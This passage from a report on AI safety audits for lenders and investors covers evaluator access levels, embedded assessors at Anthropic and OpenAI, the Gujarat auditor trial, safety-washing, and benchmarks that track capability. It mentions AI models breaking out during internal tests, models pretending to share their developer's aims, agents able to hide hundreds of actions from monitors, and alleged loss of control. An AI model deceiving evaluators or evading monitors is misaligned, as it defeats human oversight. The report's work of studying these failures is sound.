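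| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws wrong conclusions about a company from accurate findings about what was examined. An auditor might study the flagship product and miss a riskier model that only staff use. A company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a company with a well-defended public product might store its model weights carelessly. The July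 break-ins happened during internal testing, so an auditor who examined only released products would have had no reason to find them.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report among the first audits to reach it. Evaluators in those early audits had limited access. They could query the models, including versions without the usual refusals, and read their chains of thought. They also got a few internal documents, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company about specific facts. Assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks.

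At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads unredacted safety arguments, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expected this to become possible by mid-2026.

Sampling would still miss rare events. Anthropic found its first three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. If each had happened in a single run, an auditor who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Asking for every run with internet access would have worked far better if Anthropic's list of those runs had been complete, but it was incomplete.

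Levels 3 and 4 depend on tools that don't yet work at the necessary scale. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs a tamper-resistant record of what all the company's chips were doing. Researchers have proposed cryptographic records, but no frontier developer could hand an auditor a complete set. A level 4 auditor would also take chips apart to look for tampering, make unannounced inspections and compare the findings of separate teams. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon. A financier in 2026 therefore can't buy assurance that would be reliable even if the developer were determined to lie.

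### What a shared audit could save

Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would lower the cost and complexity of due diligence, because many organisations could rely on one assessment instead of each doing its own. This point is about businesses and government agencies that adopt AI, but they expect audits to give investors better-founded confidence too. They also expect audits to ease Akerlof's problem. If outsiders could see which developers spent money on safety, careless developers could no longer make the same claims while spending less.

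No bank would order a $1 million audit alone, because it would use up half of a good year's $2 million margin on the hypothetical $100 million loan. If 100 lenders split the cost, each would pay $10,000. The whole audit would cost less than 0.002% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May.

Nobody has measured this predicted saving, though. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess models and could gain from wider demand for audits. A lender would also need information that a safety audit doesn't cover. An auditor could find that a developer had excellent safeguards without assessing whether it could pay its computing bills during a three-month pause.

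### METR inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company devices, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

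Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR's team is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights, while those in the lowest do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic said it might later widen SecureBio's access and rights. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

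Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it counts as expertise the ability to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some details would help criminals and others are commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material.

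Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he notes that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal powers of a bank examiner.

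### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a different subject.

Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect the attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities for that work. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

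The table sets these terms beside Anthropic's. The OpenAI details come mostly from the companies' announcements, as thezvi quotes or summarises them.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Publication | Redaction | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Not reported | No approval needed | Narrow categories set in advance, and METR can criticise the cuts | METR takes no payment |
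| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six staff, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Four months | Two reports | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Not reported |
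| OpenAI and METR | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | Not reported | Not reported |

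METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to level 2, because it has broad access across the company. The OpenAI agreements together cover more subjects, but nobody has the job of combining the results into a judgement of the whole company. thezvi objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a lender would most want to know.

The main complaint is that the assessors seem to have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve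 OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) thezvi quotes three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face inquiry and whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators. The researchers see the terms as a retreat that would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. thezvi thinks the firings may make other employees less willing to talk to assessors.

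OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but a source who must go through the company first is much less likely to report a problem. The break-ins stayed hidden for months partly because nobody brought the relevant records to the right people.

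### What the insiders have published

The most substantial result so far is METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and was separate from the embedded team's. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that figure.

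Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR had included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An investor who read every public document would have missed that difference, so METR's access clearly added something. METR also added scepticism. When Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

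Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, since publication might increase the danger METR was measuring. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence.

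The report came out five days before Anthropic's roadshow began. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on a project that was not her own, read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Share buyers could see that a serious outside body had raised the possibility, but not the evidence that would settle it.

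METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't say what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

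That exercise clearly improved OpenAI's safety. Financiers learned less from it, because a lender who read the summary would know that outsiders had found serious flaws but would have only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. A lender could require the same evaluators to return as a condition of the loan, without needing to understand the flaws.

Expert evaluators also have trouble with the volume of evidence. In the Hugging Face inquiry, researchers from METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than people. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

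### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which worries some of the experts Reuters spoke to. Payment is less of a problem at METR than at most auditors because it is funded by donations and accepts no fee for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they sell model use (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

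Access can influence an evaluator much as a fee would. An organisation that studies frontier models depends on their developers for access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. This pressure isn't always decisive. METR criticised the February risk report, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards.

Evaluators have their own conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company, but rules for individuals don't address an organisation's dependence on its clients. Financial auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a possible threat to their independence. A specialist firm that audited only five frontier developers and charged each the same would get 20% of its revenue from each.

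Goodfire is the hardest case. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and to thezvi it looks like ordinary contracting. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a supplier that helps debug a company's training runs is poorly placed to tell lenders that the training is unsafe.

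Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend one because, with a few exceptions they cite, there is little evidence about which works. The best-known experiment on the question took place among factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

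Gujarat, a state in western India, required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years, leaving the other 240 under the old one.

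Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting plants choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest average effect that came mostly from the heaviest polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence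 alone does not explain the false reports.

The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can matter more than its skill. But every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to transfer to AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating, so a different result from a second evaluator wouldn't prove that METR had been careless or dishonest. Repeat checks would work better on questions of fact, such as whether the list of monitored runs was complete or whether staff followed the release procedure.

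Assigning auditors to developers at random requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on safety evaluation of frontier AI in late 2025, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 people, which might have been METR's entire staff. These groups also specialise, so random assignment might send experts on deception to examine biological risks.

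The central fund is the easiest feature to copy. Financiers, insurers or developers could pay into a pool that hired evaluators, so no developer would be the customer. But Gujarat's regulator could compel plants to let auditors in, whereas a fund without legal powers would need each developer's permission.

### Duties now forming

Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its new agreements support its commitments under the accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessment of one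 training run is much narrower than an audit of a company's controls, so the four agreements don't show financiers that OpenAI has the external auditor the accord describes.

ITPro also reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI that week, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state has not yet proved this. Unlike an embedded evaluator, a court can order a company to hand over its Slack messages.

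In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta has not signed. In the United States, Illinois SB 315 would introduce audits from 2028, after many of the loans now financing AI data centres will have started.

As drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. A register would help a lender avoid unqualified or disgraced auditors, but enrolment alone wouldn't show that an auditor could judge a frontier model.

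The original version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage caused by their AI. The defence would have better protected their lenders, by making a ruinous judgment less likely, but left the people harmed worse off. A certificate from a lax body would have reduced the lender's risk without making the model safer.

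### Who may rely on a report

None of the published reports or announced arrangements is addressed to lenders or investors. METR writes for the public, while Goodfire's main readers and the recipients of the 61-page report are at OpenAI. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose wouldn't automatically change this. Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while other outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

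The addressee of a report can affect who may sue if the report turns out to be careless. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a balance sheet certified by the accountants Touche, Niven when it lent money to a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue the accountants for negligence, because their duty of care was to their client, though it left room for a claim of fraud. New York courts have since let some lenders sue for negligence when the accountant knew that a particular lender would rely on the work for a particular purpose and dealt with the lender on that basis. California's Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of who can sue in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992).

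These cases concern accountants, and no court seems to have applied them to an AI evaluator. By the same reasoning, a bank that relied on METR's public report to make a loan would probably have no claim if METR had been careless. A lender could ask an evaluator to address a report to it and accept responsibility, as lenders often ask independent engineers to do on construction projects. Share buyers could sue an evaluator that agreed to be named as an expert in a prospectus, so evaluators have a good reason to refuse.

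A legal claim against an evaluator might not be worth much anyway. A non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't repay a $100 million loan, so a lender could recover little beyond what the evaluator's insurance covered. An evaluator that accepted liability might also write more cautiously and fill its reports with the kind of general warnings found in a company prospectus.

### Judging the assurer

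A good evaluator has the information and expertise that a financier lacks. The financier receives only a conclusion and has to decide how much to trust the people who reached it. The financier's lack of expertise still matters, but less, because much of the evidence that Goldman says a novice can use is about people rather than technology.

A credit officer could learn a lot about METR without understanding any of its tests. METR takes no fee, has publicly disagreed with a developer that later gave it more access, and has admitted that its staff disagreed about the November evidence. The officer would find less information of this kind about Goodfire or Transluce. The officer could also read what each evaluator says it couldn't examine. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, and a long list would be a reason for caution even if every finding were favourable.

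The officer would have more trouble if two respectable evaluators disagreed, or if all of them agreed because they had learned their methods from one another. The field is so small that agreement between METR and Apollo is weaker evidence than agreement between two accounting firms with separate training and staff. The financier would also still have to make some decisions itself. For example, METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was moving, but a lender would have to decide whether to finance research that had doubled its pace.

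An audit is itself a credence good, since careful and careless audits look alike until something goes wrong. In a trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, a second engineer repeated some of the readings. If the developer allowed it, financiers could similarly pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the first one's factual checks, such as whether particular weaknesses were fixed. They could compare the two sets of answers without knowing machine learning.

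## How due diligence can reward paperwork over safeguards

A financier who can't judge whether a safeguard works can still check whether a developer has a safety policy, a committee and a report from an outside evaluator. These checks are cheap, and a bank can run the same ones on every borrower. But if financiers give better terms to developers that pass more of them, developers will produce whatever passes, even if it doesn't prevent accidents.

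### Box-checking and safety-washing

Box-checking is due diligence that records whether a document or procedure exists, not whether it works. In June 2026 a bank could have asked OpenAI whether it monitored its models' reasoning, ticked "yes" and asked nothing further. The answer would have been true, but OpenAI did not run those monitors on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

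Safety-washing is presenting a developer as safer than its practices make it, with claims that go beyond the evidence. Developers, underwriters, fund managers and rating firms can all do it.

The part of the definition about evidence separates safety-washing from honest error, such as when a developer tests a model thoroughly, reports the results fairly and still turns out to be wrong. Safety-washing also differs from fraud, because it may involve no false statement. Fraud requires the speaker to make a false statement to get money, either knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true.

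| | Where the fault lies | Must the developer be less safe than it appears? | Must anyone intend to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-checking | In how someone investigates | No | No |
| Honest error | In the result of a sound investigation | Yes | No |
| Safety-washing | In a claim that goes beyond its evidence | Yes | No |
| Fraud about safety | In a statement the speaker knows is false or doesn't care about | Yes | Yes |

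A checklist used in good faith can lead to unintended safety-washing. Suppose an analyst correctly records that a developer has 18 of the 20 documents on a list. The credit committee summarizes this as "strong safety practices", and the fund then says in its brochure that it invests in safe AI. Everyone has been honest, but the brochure's claim about safety is based on a count of documents.

### Hard cases

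A developer can follow its safety framework exactly even if the framework is too weak to prevent serious harm. If an auditor accurately reports that this developer "complies with its framework" and a lender repeats this as "an auditor found the developer safe", the lender is safety-washing. The auditor is not, because the report claimed only compliance.

A benchmark score can rise only because a model has become more capable. The model may make fewer mistakes, and the developer can fairly report the score. But the developer is safety-washing if it presents the rise as the result of its safety work, or as a sign that the model is less dangerous overall, because greater ability could also make the model more useful to an attacker.

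A small change of wording can also turn an honest answer into safety-washing. In May 2026 Anthropic could fairly have said that it knew of no break-ins by its models, but it did not have the evidence to say there had been none. A bank could easily lose that distinction when summarising the answer.

Box-checking can also make a developer look worse than it is. A developer that has excellent security but publishes little about it would fail many of the checks, and a lender might charge it more than a rival with better documents and weaker security.

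### How a reward can make a developer less safe

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when one party pays another to do several jobs but can measure only some of them well. In their standard example, a teacher paid for test scores may spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or creative thinking. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the work well.

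Suppose a developer has 10 units of staff time for safety. Each unit spent on documentation earns 3 points on the financiers' checklist and cuts the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. Each unit spent on safeguard work, such as building monitors, earns 1 point and cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer $200 million.

If financiers don't reward points, a unit of documentation saves the developer $0.2 million in expected accident costs (0.1% of $200 million) and a unit of safeguard work saves it $1 million, so it does only safeguard work. Now suppose financiers pay *r* million dollars a point. A unit of documentation earns three points and a unit of safeguard work earns one, so they are worth 0.2 + 3*r* and 1 + *r* million dollars to the developer. Documentation is worth more when *r* exceeds 0.4.

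| Payment per point | Value of a unit of documentation | Value of a unit of safeguard work | What the developer does | Points earned | Cut in accident risk | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.2 million | $1.0 million | Only safeguards | 10 | 5 percentage points | Nothing |
| $0.3 million | $1.1 million | $1.3 million | Only safeguards | 10 | 5 percentage points | $3 million |
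| $0.5 million | $1.7 million | $1.5 million | Only documentation | 30 | 1 percentage point | $15 million |

If financiers pay $0.3 million per point of the score, they pay for work the developer would have done anyway. If they pay $0.5 million per point, they pay five times as much in total and the score triples, but the developer's accident risk is 4 percentage points higher than if they had paid nothing. For a lender that would lose its whole $100 million in an accident, the higher risk adds $4 million to expected losses.

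Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for more complicated cases. If only one of two tasks is measurable, the best reward for it is positive or negative depending on the sign of

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more work on the measurable and unmeasurable tasks, respectively. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much work on the unmeasurable task the agent drops for each extra unit of work on the measurable one. If documents and safeguards simply compete for the same hours, the ratio is 1. If financiers could measure only documentation, the expression in this example would be negative ($0.2 million minus $1 million), so they would do better to discourage documentation than to pay for it.

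The ratio can also be negative, because work on one task sometimes makes the other easier. For example, a monitoring team can use a complete list of test runs to decide where to look, so rewarding that kind of document could increase both paperwork and safeguards.

The example also assumes that staff can switch freely between the two kinds of work, that each additional unit is as useful as the one before, and that the developer cares only about money. But a policy writer can't easily build a monitor, and many safety researchers would refuse to stop their work to fill in forms, so the shift would be weaker and a developer would probably end up with a mixture of the two. The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If an accident would cost outsiders $2 billion, the extra 4 percentage points of risk would cost them $80 million on average.

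### When the reward pays for more staff

So far the developer has had a fixed amount of staff time, but financiers' money could pay for more. Suppose each extra unit of staff time costs $1.2 million. With no reward, the developer won't hire, because a unit of safeguard work saves it only $1 million. With a reward of $0.3 million a point, a unit of safeguard work is worth $1.3 million to the developer and a unit of documentation $1.1 million, so it hires and puts the new staff on safeguards. Five extra units would bring the cut in risk to 7.5 percentage points. Any reward between $0.2 million and $0.4 million a point would also lead the developer to hire for safeguards.

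With a reward of $0.5 million a point, the developer also hires, but the new staff write documents too. It would then need 50 units of staff, five times its original team, to cut risk by the 5 percentage points it achieved without a reward.

Real checklists have a limited number of boxes, which helps. Suppose documentation can earn at most 30 points, so the first 10 units of staff time go on documents and the rest on safeguards. With 18 units, the developer cuts risk by 1 percentage point through documents and 4 through safeguards. That total of 5 points is what the original 10 units would achieve with no reward, so the team must grow by more than 80% before the reward makes the developer safer.

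No study seems to have tested whether financiers' questions have shifted an AI developer's staff towards paperwork. Any effect is probably small, because financiers currently pay little for safety evidence. The closest evidence comes from investors' attempts to reward companies for treating the environment and workers well.

### Ratings that disagree

Many investors rely on ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

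Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. Differences in how agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in which subjects the agencies covered accounted for 38%, and differences in the weight they gave each subject accounted for 6%.

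Frontier safety would probably have the same problem. Two raters could give monitoring the same weight and still reach different ratings because one counts monitoring tools and the other counts missed incidents. A common list of topics would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well in one of an agency's categories tended to score well in its others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after controlling for the company and the category. An AI developer with a reputation for caution might similarly get generous scores on practices the rater had barely examined.

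Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas rated companies pay for credit ratings. ESG raters therefore have less reason to flatter companies, but their ratings still disagree. Careful raters can differ, so disagreement doesn't prove box-checking. But it lets a company publicise whichever rating suits it, and means that a manager who aims at one rating may neglect what the others cover.

### Loans tied to sustainability

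Banks have already tried to reward good conduct through loan contracts. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate falls if the borrower meets targets such as lower emissions, and may rise if it misses them. The borrower can spend the money on anything, whereas a green loan must finance environmental projects.

In *ESG Lending*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied 1,831 sustainability-linked loans worth $989 billion from 2016 to 2021. For 37% of the loans, they found no public information about which measurable targets affected the interest rate. They compared the borrowers' ESG scores before and after the loan with those of similar companies that never took one. Borrowers with public targets kept their good scores but showed no consistent improvement. In the main comparison, the scores of borrowers with undisclosed targets fell by 2.5 to 3 points relative to other companies,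 about 30% of the lead that sustainability-linked borrowers had held beforehand.

Because ESG scores are unreliable, Kim and colleagues also checked greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, which rose at the companies with undisclosed targets. The researchers interpreted this as greenwashing (the environmental counterpart of safety-washing), in which the label replaced costly effort.

The financial incentive was often tiny. In one contract, a change of one notch in the borrower's sustainability rating moved the interest rate by 0.025 percentage points. On a $100 million loan, that is $25,000 a year, too little to change anything in the multitask example. Yet once fees were included, borrowers paid up to 0.18 percentage points more than on comparable ordinary loans, or $180,000 a year on a loan of that size. They seem to have valued the label far more than the discount. A developer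 could likewise want a safety-linked loan mainly for the press release, which might influence share buyers, whose money matters much more. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May 2026 round, a price just 0.1% higher would have been worth nearly $1 billion to its shareholders.

*Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* (Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, 2023) scored the targets on six criteria, including whether they mattered to the business and whether an outsider checked them. The average loan scored 3.47 out of 6. Only 15% had a clear benchmark for judging how ambitious the target was, and only half required outside verification at least once a year. Loans with more targets tended to score lower, which is a reason to doubt that making a checklist longer will improve it. Auzepy and colleagues found no significant change in borrowers'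 ESG performance after they took out the loans.

*Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) reports the result closest to what the multitask model predicts. Over three years, borrowers whose loans had clear, measurable environmental targets gained about 8 points more on a 100-point environmental score than other sustainability-linked borrowers. Their carbon emissions did not fall significantly, as one would expect if companies worked on what raters could see. However, only 44 loans in the sample had clear targets, and three years may be too short to rebuild a factory. Green loans, which restrict how the money is spent, were followed by large falls in emissions, though the sample had only 30 of them.

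Other research is more favourable. *Green versus Sustainable Loans* reports that companies' environmental and governance scores rose after they took sustainability-linked loans, though their conduct may not have improved as much.

Banks may also simply choose good borrowers. In the March 2026 revision of *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, Du, Harford and Shin found that borrowers with sustainability-linked loans defaulted less often, mostly because they had been safer to begin with. Their 2023 draft had found no evidence that banks mainly chose low-risk borrowers, so the result may not be settled. Banks that made these loans attracted deposits at first but later lost them, which Du and colleagues link to growing suspicion of greenwashing. Such lending has declined since its peak in 2021. If financiers applied a "safe AI" label as loosely, people might stop believing it even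 when a developer had earned it.

### Auditing the controls instead of the work

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a more general version of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argued that auditors rarely had the time or knowledge to inspect the work itself, so they increasingly inspected the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then had to produce records that auditors could check.

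Power thought auditing could fail in two opposite ways. In decoupling, the organisation sets up a separate unit to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, so staff begin to choose tasks that leave good records. For example, a safety team might replace an open-ended search for unknown dangers with a standard test.

A frontier developer could decouple its paperwork from its practice by keeping one policy for regulators and another that its engineers follow. Having two documents, as Anthropic does, doesn't prove this, because there can be ordinary legal reasons to keep them separate. Power supported his interpretation with cases and did not measure how often audits fail, so his book is more useful to a financier for recognizing decoupling than for estimating how likely it is.

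### A certified company with intruders inside

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. The card companies required such firms to meet a shared security standard, and in April 2008 an outside assessor certified that Heartland met it. Intruders had already entered its corporate network through a flaw in a web page in late December 2007. In 2008 they reached the payment system and installed software that copied card numbers. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009, and US prosecutors later said about 130 million card numbers had been stolen. The breach cost the company roughly $140 million before insurance payments.

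Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, told CSO magazine that audits by the company's security assessors had been "of no value whatsoever". He had an obvious interest in blaming them, and security specialists answered that meeting a standard had never guaranteed security. But the certificate's main users had been misled. The assessment concentrated on systems that handled card data, and the attack began outside them, so a lender holding the certificate would have had accurate information about only part of the company.

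Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms after the breach, and one of its executives said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If a breach is always taken as proof that the company had fallen out of compliance, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. A financier who relies on certificates should ask what would lead the certifying body to admit that its test had failed.

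### Safety scores that measure something else

AI developers also report numerical scores, which look more solid than a list of policies. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They use the title word more narrowly than this report does, to mean passing off gains in capability as progress on safety.

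Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, which tested skills such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation between models and served as a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

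| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

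For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore improve its result on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported one bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark had a 76.8% correlation with capability and its creators had meant it as a comparison for another test.

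A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that knows more facts will spread fewer false ones. A badly designed test could have a low correlation simply because its results are random. Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and a financier could ask for that figure without knowing how to build a test.

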